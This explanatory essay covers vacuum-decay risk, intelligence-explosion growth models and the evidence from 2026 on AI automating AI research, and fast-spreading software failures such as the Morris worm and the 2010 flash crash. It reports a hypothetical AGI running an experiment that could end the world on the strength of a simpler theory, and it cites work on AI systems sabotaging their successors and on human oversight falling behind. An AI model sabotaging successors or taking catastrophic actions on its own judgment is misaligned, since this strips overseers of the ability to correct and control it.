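The Standard Model, the theory of all the known particles and forces except gravity, probably makes our vacuum metastable. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) uses a top-quark mass of 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7 GeV. The vacuum would be stable if the mass were below about 171.1 GeV, which is only 1.9 standard deviations lower. The Higgs boson's mass adds less to the doubt because physicists know it so precisely. It would have to be 24 standard deviations higher to make the vacuum stable.

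Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, cite a slightly higher limit on the top quark's mass for a stable vacuum, 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. They review measurements of the mass, some above this limit and others below it.

| How physicists obtained the top-quark mass | Mass (GeV) | Compared with the limit (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, from rates of top-quark production | 170.5 ± 0.8 | 1.0 below |
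| CMS, from the quark's decay products | 171.77 ± 0.37 | 0.2 above |
| Average of results from production rates | 172.1 ± 0.6 | 0.6 above |
| ATLAS and CMS combined, from decay products | 172.52 ± 0.33 | 1.0 above |
| Global fit that includes pairs of top quarks briefly binding together | 172.81 ± 0.26 | 1.3 above |

The lowest value is probably too low, since CMS estimated that effects it had left out would add about 1 GeV. The values from decay products are measurements of a setting in simulation software, which may differ from the mass in the stability limit by 0.35 to 0.9 GeV, about as much as the gaps in the table. Hiller and colleagues estimate that settling the question would require measurements two to three times as precise.

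Even then, the answer would hold only if no undiscovered particles changed the curve. New particles could make the vacuum stable. But Detering, Enguita and colleagues point out in *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound* (2025) that new particles could also make the vacuum unstable at far lower energies than the Standard Model suggests.

### What cosmic rays have tested

In *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983), Hut and Rees used the cosmic-ray argument to show that particle accelerators would not trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic rays occasionally collide with each other in space at energies of up to 10¹¹ GeV, about seven million times the energy of a collision at the LHC. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that many such collisions happened close enough and long enough ago that, if one had triggered decay, the resulting bubble would have reached us by now. This evidence is subject to a bias,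 because survivors would see an intact universe however common vacuum decay was, but Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for that bias works for vacuum decay.

The argument holds for machines that collide particles two at a time. In 1984 Hut extended it to heavy nuclei and again found no reason to worry.

Strumia's calculations give a stronger reason to think that two-particle collisions are safe. A bubble big enough to grow would contain about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, and the chance that a collision between two particles produces this arrangement is roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Even on the most generous assumptions, fewer than e¹⁶⁰ cosmic-ray collisions have reached the necessary energy, so the expected number of bubbles is below e⁻⁸⁴⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶⁵. We would therefore expect to see an intact universe whether or not the vacuum is metastable, so the cosmic-ray collisions have not tested whether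 it is.

A machine that brought 1,000 Higgs bosons together would do something that has never happened in nature. By Strumia's most favourable estimate, each additional cosmic ray that has to take part in a collision makes it about 10⁴⁵ times rarer at energies near the ridge, so cosmic rays are no evidence that such a machine would be safe.

### Five hundred joules in the wrong place

If the ridge is at 10¹⁰ GeV, the smallest bubble that could grow would need about 500 joules, which an electric kettle uses in a quarter of a second. If the ridge is further out, the energy rises in proportion. The hard part would be concentrating that energy, in the right form, in a region about three billion times narrower than a proton.

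Simply colliding many beams of protons or electrons at one point would not trigger vacuum decay. The collision would create an extremely hot plasma, and heat makes it harder to push the Higgs field over the energy barrier. For the same reason, the early universe could have been enormously hot without decaying.

Strumia considers making the Higgs bosons separately, by colliding muons (heavier relatives of electrons) with their antiparticles, and aiming all the bosons at one point. Each muon would need about 10⁹ GeV. Reaching that energy with existing methods would take a straight accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, according to the forum essay *Destroying the universe*. The Higgs bosons would travel less than half a thousandth of a millimetre before decaying, so every collision would have to happen within that distance of that point.

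Only about one muon encounter in 100 million would make a Higgs boson, even in a perfect machine. Making 1,000 would take about 100 billion encounters, and the debris from the failed ones would probably ruin the arrangement. The bosons would also have to form a single wave converging from all directions, but an ordinary collision produces a boson that moves in only one direction. Strumia describes these ideas as "futuristic and unrealistic".

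Another possible trigger is a microscopic black hole. Some physicists calculate that one would make the vacuum around it decay quickly, but Strumia and others think the decay would still be extremely slow. According to *Destroying the universe*, a machine using today's methods would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way to accelerate muons to the energy needed to make such a black hole. Stronger electric fields could shorten the machine, but nobody knows how to produce them in an accelerator.

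The essay's author thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable in some way, and a 25 per cent chance that a very advanced civilization could deliberately trigger its decay. The author considers it very unlikely that this could be done with the resources of the Earth or the solar system. These are personal guesses. Most of the 25 per cent depends on a theory of gravity that nobody has yet worked out, and only about 10 percentage points come from the known route through the Higgs field.

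### What 20 physicists thought

Few other people have tried to put numbers on the question. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) sent a survey to 105 physicists, and 20 replied. Their average estimate of the chance that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent.

The answers behind that average fall into three groups of similar size. Seven respondents gave between 70 and 95 per cent, mainly because the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, and many of them doubted that the model still holds at energies so far beyond any experiment. The other six answered 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

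The survey then asked how likely it was, if the vacuum is metastable, that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger its decay, on purpose or by accident. Of the 20 replies, eleven were zero, five were 90 per cent or more, one was 10 per cent and one was 50 per cent. The paper doesn't account for the other two. Its reported mean of 18.8 per cent can't be right, because the mean would be at least 25.5 per cent even if the other two were zero.

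The reported standard deviation of 42 points is also impossible with a mean of 18.8, because the standard deviation of 20 answers between 0 and 100 with that mean could be at most about 40. It does fit the 18 answers that the paper describes, whose mean is between 28 and 31 per cent, so the mistake is probably in the reported mean. In any case, hardly anyone gave an answer close to the mean.

Four of the respondents who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would have happened already, either in the hot early universe or in some violent natural event since. Three thought the energy needed was out of reach or that quantum theory ruled out triggering the decay. Two said that experiments act only locally and can't affect the Higgs vacuum.

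The respondents who answered 90 per cent or more all reasoned that a determined civilization with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested artificial black holes and accelerators as large as the Sun.

Neither side's main argument is convincing. Nature has never brought 1,000 Higgs bosons together in the right way, so the long history of the universe doesn't show that doing so would be harmless. Vacuum decay would start in one place and spread, so experiments aren't safe just because they act locally. But those who think technology could trigger the decay assume that if the laws of physics allow a state to exist, they also allow someone to build it. Strumia's work on muon beams is a reason to doubt this, because the same laws limit the tools available to build it.

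The 20 respondents were not a random sample. Physicists who find vacuum decay interesting may have been more likely to reply, and 85 per cent of the respondents had published on it. Some who declined feared that the media would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to lower their estimates. *Vacuum Decay*, their forum post about the survey, adds that scientists in China could not open the online form. It also reports a mean of 36.3 per cent on the second question among the respondents who had published on the subject and were most confident in their answers, though this figure may also be wrong.

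Stone and colleagues say the results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities. That is fair, because the question was about arbitrarily advanced technology. The question also combined accidents with deliberate attempts, and the word "reliably" seems to exclude a rare accident.

### An AI that prefers the simpler theory

An AGI would face the same physical barriers as people. It might design a better accelerator, but someone would still have to build it. AGI matters more for hazards in physics that nobody understands yet. If AI systems do most of the research, people may rely on them to judge which experiments are safe, and an AI could give an honest assessment based on a wrong theory.

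Suppose an AGI finds two theories that fit every observation so far, from accelerators to exploding stars. Our vacuum is stable in the simpler theory but metastable in the other, where a certain experiment would trigger its decay by creating conditions that never occur in nature. Scientists generally prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. An AGI that did the same would conclude that the experiment was safe and might run it. Nobody would have intended any harm, so this would be a Type-0 vulnerability.

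The usual reply is that an AGI able to run such an experiment would probably know about the danger, since vacuum decay is not an obscure idea. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future, describes a "small industry" of work on it, including the possibility that a civilization might trigger it by accident. Even an AGI with no concern for people would usually have a reason to be careful, because the decay would destroy the AGI and whatever it was trying to achieve.

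This reply is persuasive for hazards that physicists have already described, but much less so for one that nobody has thought of. An AGI could also know about a danger and still give it too little weight. One way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a theory's starting probability for every extra bit of information needed to state it. If the dangerous theory needs 20 more bits than the safe one, it starts about a million times less likely. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the data don't change those odds.

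An AGI that adopted only the best theory would treat the risk as zero, while one that considered both theories would put it at about one in a million, which is far too high for an experiment that could destroy everything within reach. Ord and colleagues made the same correction to safety reports. More observations could safely show which theory was true only if the theories disagreed about something harmless as well as about the dangerous experiment.

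The AGI could concentrate on theories that give a definite mechanism for a catastrophe. It would not have to avoid every experiment that is dangerous under some imaginable theory, just as people don't have to avoid dropping pencils because someone could imagine a theory that makes it dangerous.

The Standard Model with nothing added probably makes the Higgs vacuum metastable, while many of the theories that would make it stable add particles. An AGI that chose the simplest theory today would therefore take the danger of vacuum decay seriously. For it to overlook the danger, the danger would have to come from physics missing from the Standard Model.

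The size of the machines should also give people time to object. Nobody could secretly build an accelerator longer than the distance to the Moon, and other scientists and AI systems could check the safety argument during construction. People would get no such warning of a hazard that needed only a small laboratory, but nobody has proposed a way for such a laboratory to trigger vacuum decay.

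## AI research that speeds itself up

Triggering vacuum decay would take enormous new machines, but a chain reaction in AI research could run on computers that companies already own. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

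Good's argument shows that there is a feedback loop, but not that the loop is above the threshold for runaway growth. If each machine added only half as much improvement as the one before, all the later machines together would add no more than the first did.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence on how strong the loop is. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI research until years of progress take months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture.

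### The growth equation

Their model follows two quantities. *A* is the quality of AI software, and *E* is the amount of effective research labour, whether people or AI systems do the work. Software improves at the speed

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, so doubling the labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If *β* were 0, a fixed research staff could improve software by the same percentage every year. If it were 1, they would add the same absolute amount every year, a shrinking percentage of the total.

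Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with a constant times *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + *ε*), with *ε* = *λ* − *β*

where *c* is a constant that sets the starting speed. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *cA*^*ε*. If *ε* is positive, the growth rate rises as software improves. Each doubling of *A* then takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If *ε* is negative, each doubling takes longer.

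Researchers usually express this threshold as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is above 1 exactly when *ε* is positive. The ratio resembles the multiplication factor *k* of a nuclear chain reaction, but a chain reaction with *k* below 1 dies out, while AI research with *r* below 1 continues at a slowing pace.

Chan and colleagues took their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI. The averages across the three are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *ε* is 0.39 and *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling therefore takes 76 per cent (2^(−0.39)) as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model.

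| Doubling of *A* | Duration | Total time (months) | Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 | 11 times |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 | 220 times |
| All | | 19.0 | no limit |

Chan and colleagues give 17 months as the time when progress becomes more than ten times as fast as at the start. This is easy to confuse with the date when *A* becomes infinite, which can also come out at about 17 months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a growth rate of 0.154 per month, which would double *A* in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. *A* then becomes infinite after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) months, or 16.65. But the growth rate starts rising at once, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the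 first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, *A* becomes infinite after 19 months.

In either version, the clock starts only when AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down before *A* becomes infinite, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. By the twentieth doubling in the table, software would have to become twice as good in 19 hours, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than anything in the table. For simplicity, the calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data.

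An older example shows how little such a date can mean. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, as Li and colleagues recount. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the population becoming infinite.

Growth could also stop long before it reached any physical limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord lists several possible ceilings. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a limit well below what physics allows, and some skills may need training data that nobody has. The meaning of an infinite value also depends on what *A* measures. If *A* measured the average time between an AI's mistakes, an infinite value would only mean that the AI had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

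### How much depends on *r*

The estimates of *r* are consistent with very different futures. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent interval for one of the three subfields runs from 0.73 to 2.09. With *β* fixed at 1.01 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, the model gives these results.

| *r* | Duration of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Time to infinity |
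|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.21 times | about 10 years | never |
| 1.00 | the same | 45 months | never |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 18 months | 19 months |
| 2.09 | 0.46 times | 8 months | 8 months |

At 1.40, *λ* is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that *λ* is normally at most 1 in this kind of model, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and the loop would not run away.

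But historical data give a better estimate of the ratio than of either exponent, because in a period of steady growth the equation makes *r* equal to the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. A lower *λ* would therefore probably come with a lower *β*. The ratio determines whether growth runs away, but the difference between the exponents affects how soon. With *λ* = 1 and the same *r*, *β* would be 0.72, and the model would reach infinity after about 26 months instead of 19.

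A more serious problem for the estimate is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, and some software improvements help only on large computers. Ho and Whitfill may therefore have credited researchers with gains that came from hardware, which would make their *r* too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low.

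One number may not be enough to describe the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that make AI cheaper to run from gains that make it more capable. Each has its own version of *r*, and growth speeds up without limit only if both are above 1. Having many cheap AI researchers would not be enough if they kept failing at the same problems. The paper also points out that AI research has used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

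### Why any fixed delay prevents infinity

The equation assumes that every improvement helps with research the moment somebody finds it. In practice, developers first have to train, test and install a new model. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay, *D*, so that the research labour available today depends on how good the software was at time *t* − *D*:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*(*t*)^(1 − *β*) × *A*(*t* − *D*)^*λ*

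This *c* is again a constant. Substituting *B* = *A*^*β* simplifies the equation to

d*B*/d*t* = *C* × *B*(*t* − *D*)^*r*

where *C* is another constant. If *D* is three months, progress during the next three months depends only on software from the previous three. That software had a finite quality, so it can produce only finite progress. The same applies to the following three months, and so on. *A* is therefore finite at every date, however large *r* is.

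Ord reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He compares the time each loop takes to the generation time of a nuclear chain reaction, the average time between one fission and the next. For *A* to become infinite by a certain date, the loop would have to run infinitely many times before then, so the time per loop would have to shrink towards zero. If that time can't fall below some minimum, even enormous gains per loop can't make *A* infinite.

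Ord doubts that the time each loop of improvement takes could shrink so far. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools it works with in seconds, but such loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of useful changes. Improving the initial training methods takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades. He thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a much faster but constant growth rate, and finally level off.

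A delay makes the mathematics less extreme but would not necessarily make the world safer. With *D* at three months and *r* at 1.39, Li and colleagues find that the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good about six months later, and 100 million times as good after about 13 months. People would be no more able to keep up with this than with the version that reaches infinity.

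### How uncertain the date is, and how late the warning

Research advances in steps that come at unpredictable times, so Li and colleagues replaced smooth growth with improvements that arrive at random, more often as *A* rises. They assumed that every improvement multiplies *A* by the same amount. The threshold stays at *r* = 1, but the model now gives a range of dates. They then asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

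| Effect of each improvement on *A* | Average date of infinity (months) | 90 per cent range (months) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time of detection (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent better | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent better | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twice as good | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
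| Ten times as good | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the timing is fairly predictable and observers get early warning. If it depends on a few breakthroughs, they learn that progress is accelerating only when the process is nearly over. Nobody knows which case is closer to real AI research, because no one has measured the size of a typical improvement.

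A forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the date approaches. When each improvement doubles *A*, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. If governments needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95 per cent chance of being ready, they would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The model begins at 4.5 months, so they would already be too late.

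The detection times are optimistic because Li and colleagues gave their observer the original rate of progress, the exact acceleration to look for, and a complete record of every improvement. Real observers can't be sure what to count as an improvement. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal AI model, then withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

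Randomness also matters less than uncertainty about *r*. Li and colleagues tried a range of values for *r* that matched the wide estimate of 0.73 to 2.09. In their analysis, *r* had a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. Even when it was, there was a 15 per cent chance that the explosion would take more than five years after full automation. These figures depend on the assumed range and are not a forecast.

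### What AI did for AI research in 2026

The model applies only if AI does all the research. AI companies' own data show that AI already does much of the work, though people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

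*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported this as three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, which is a poor measure of how much useful research they did. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. High-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

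Chan and colleagues report that AI at Anthropic did 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. That is a very fast rise, but it doesn't show how quickly AI will take over the remaining work. As AI does more of the tasks, the pace of research depends increasingly on those it can't do.

A better test would measure AI's judgement about research separately from its programming skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

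Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each model and the best expert on a problem needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since then.

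Measured by the quality of the final result, the models' progress has been less dramatic, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. AI's speed at reaching good solutions has improved much more than its ability to find better ones, and the growth model doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the 540 AI solutions they classified and in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. They found no component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 92 per cent of their solutions tuned or combined known methods, and the rest modified one. The tasks may not have required invention, so the results don't show whether AI is capable of it.

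The tasks were also easier to judge than most real research, because a reliable score was available within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure. They did not test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found less evidence of good judgement. Six leading models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing and ranked them before anyone ran them. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they beat choosing the experiment the model wrote first. An AI that proposes many good experiments but can't tell which is best has to run more of them, which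 uses up scarce computing power.

### How close is the threshold?

The most direct estimate, by economists led by Tom Cunningham, suggests that AI had not reached the threshold for self-sustaining progress by 2026. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, each extra point on an index of general AI ability would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent to reach that threshold, but the speed-ups that companies reported implied an increase of about 9 per cent per point. Chan and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

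The estimate left out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own results and assumed a fully automated laboratory, progress sustained itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham's group considered plausible. But if a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Automating the last part of the work therefore has an effect far out of proportion to its size.

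A lack of computing power could still slow the loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't know whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments only sometimes predict what will work at a large scale.

These uncertainties allow well-informed people to draw very different conclusions from the same year of progress. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That advance is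 good evidence that AI can solve problems whose answers a computer can check, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to study.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take longer. His median estimate was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later. In an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, one of the two compared AI to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution, which also needed new farming, transport, law and finance. Even so, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

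In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that even if AI's abilities keep growing quickly, its effects will depend largely on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

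Their argument is persuasive for effects that depend on customers adopting a product. Hospitals and governments won't reorganize every month to use a better model. Slow adoption offers less protection against an accident inside an AI company, which could use a new model for its own research on the day training ends.

### When fast progress would be a catastrophe

Faster AI progress does not by itself cause harm. If software efficiency rose a thousandfold, a company might run a thousand times as many copies of the same AI. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the individual systems need not become any more intelligent. If those copies proved theorems or made chatbots cheaper, the result could count as an intelligence explosion under the growth equation without being a disaster. AI could also become superhuman in one field, such as mathematics, long before it became superhuman in general.

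As with the faster science Nielsen describes, the danger is that hazards arrive sooner and defences don't keep up. Chan and colleagues see a greater risk of this in biology than in computer security, because a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

Speed also undermines the practice of learning from small steps, on which Google DeepMind's safety plan relies. Suppose a safety review takes three months. In the example with *r* at 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software becomes about one and a half times as good during a review that begins at the start, and 11 times as good during one that begins after the fifth doubling. By the end of the later review, the company would already have replaced the system under review, so the reviewers could do every test correctly and still miss a danger that appeared only in its successors.

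Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. An unnoticed flaw in one generation of AI systems could then affect the design of the next and cause harm that nobody intended. The same paper also discusses catastrophes that would be intended, in which AI systems sabotage their successors, or governments or companies use a sudden lead to seize power.

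Putting more AI researchers to work on oversight would help, though perhaps not enough. Li and colleagues modelled oversight as a second research field with its own *λ* and *β*. If *λ* − *β* is lower for oversight than for AI capabilities, oversight eventually falls further behind, whatever fixed share of the workforce it gets. A larger share can still provide valuable time. In another example, an ever larger share of the workforce moves to oversight and capabilities grow only exponentially, yet oversight still falls behind because its problems get harder too quickly. They recommend measuring how quickly problems get harder in real oversight research, as well as how much money goes into that research.

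## Software failures that spread faster than people could respond

Failures have already spread through ordinary computer networks faster than people could respond, without advanced AI. A self-copying program clogged the early Internet in 1988, and automated trading drove US share prices down and back up within half an hour in 2010. In late 2026, AI contributed indirectly to a third case by finding dangerous flaws in software used across much of the web, and thousands of organizations had to repair it in a hurry.

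### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Internet then had about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). The worm reached thousands of them and disrupted work and connections for many days, as Spafford recounts in *The Internet Worm Incident*. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected machines was a guess.

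Morris meant to break into other people's computers, and a jury later convicted him for it, but he did not mean to overload them. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to expose weak security with a program that would use little of each machine's time and go unnoticed.

The worm was likely to be noticed if copies piled up on machines it had already infected. Morris designed most repeat copies to stop, but he let about one in seven stay in case defences were used against the worm. He also expected restarts, which typically happened every week or two, to remove copies from a machine. The court found that these restarts would have prevented a build-up if he had not underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine.

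Comparing how fast copies are added with how fast they are lost shows his error. Suppose each copy makes *a* repeat visits a day to infected machines, and each machine restarts every 10 days. Each copy then adds an average of *a*/7 new copies a day, while a tenth of all copies are lost in restarts. The number of copies grows if *a*/7 is greater than 1/10, so anything above 0.7 repeat visits a day is enough.

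| Repeat visits by each copy | Multiplication factor *k* | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| One every two days | 0.7 | halves every 24 days |
| One a day | 1.4 | doubles every 16 days |
| One an hour | 34 | doubles every 5 hours |
| Ten an hour | 340 | doubles every 29 minutes |

These visiting rates are illustrative, but they show why letting one repeat copy in seven stay was far too many. At one visit an hour, Morris would have had to let fewer than one in 240 stay. He seems to have thought about how much his rule would reduce the copying, but copies would keep building up unless they were added more slowly than they were lost.

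The worm's growth slowed because overloaded machines ran it slowly. The worm exploited flaws in particular versions of the Unix operating system and could not infect other computers, so its growth also had a firm limit. Teams at Berkeley and MIT took the program apart and shared what they learned, according to *Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a history from the IETF, which sets Internet standards.

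Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the worm had clogged the network that carried the message, so the instructions arrived too late.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The worst part of the flash crash took less than five minutes, whereas Morris's worm took hours to overwhelm its hosts. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, quickly recovered most of the loss and ended the day 348 points down.

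That autumn, the two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their staffs' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It concentrates on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the share prices of 500 large US companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By mid-afternoon, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

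At 2.32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. It used a program that aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold anything for long, so between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000, mostly buying and reselling. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

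This rule alone could have made the selling program a runaway process. Suppose each contract it sold led to *v* trades in the following minute as other traders passed it around. The program would then sell 0.09 × *v* contracts for every contract it had sold a minute earlier, so its selling would sustain itself once *v* exceeded about 11. The report does not estimate *v*, but it describes contracts changing hands like a "hot potato". In 14 seconds just after 2.45, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

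By then the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those few seconds. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

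The pause applied only to that market. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move, and some orders could be filled only at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Prices ranged from a penny or less to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. In June the SEC began a trial of trading pauses for individual shares.

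### Who caused the crash?

The regulators' emphasis on one large sale was controversial from the start. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the sale made up less than 9 per cent of E-Mini volume while it was under way. The report's figures also weaken the explanation that this sale alone drove prices down, because the investor sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause and the rest while prices were recovering.

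Others disagreed about the high-frequency traders. Paul Zubulake, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, thought the report's most important finding was that they were not responsible. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records and found that, while prices fell, these firms traded much as they had on previous days. This partly defends the individual firms, but trading habits that are harmless on a normal day can together make a fall worse when thousands of other orders have disappeared.

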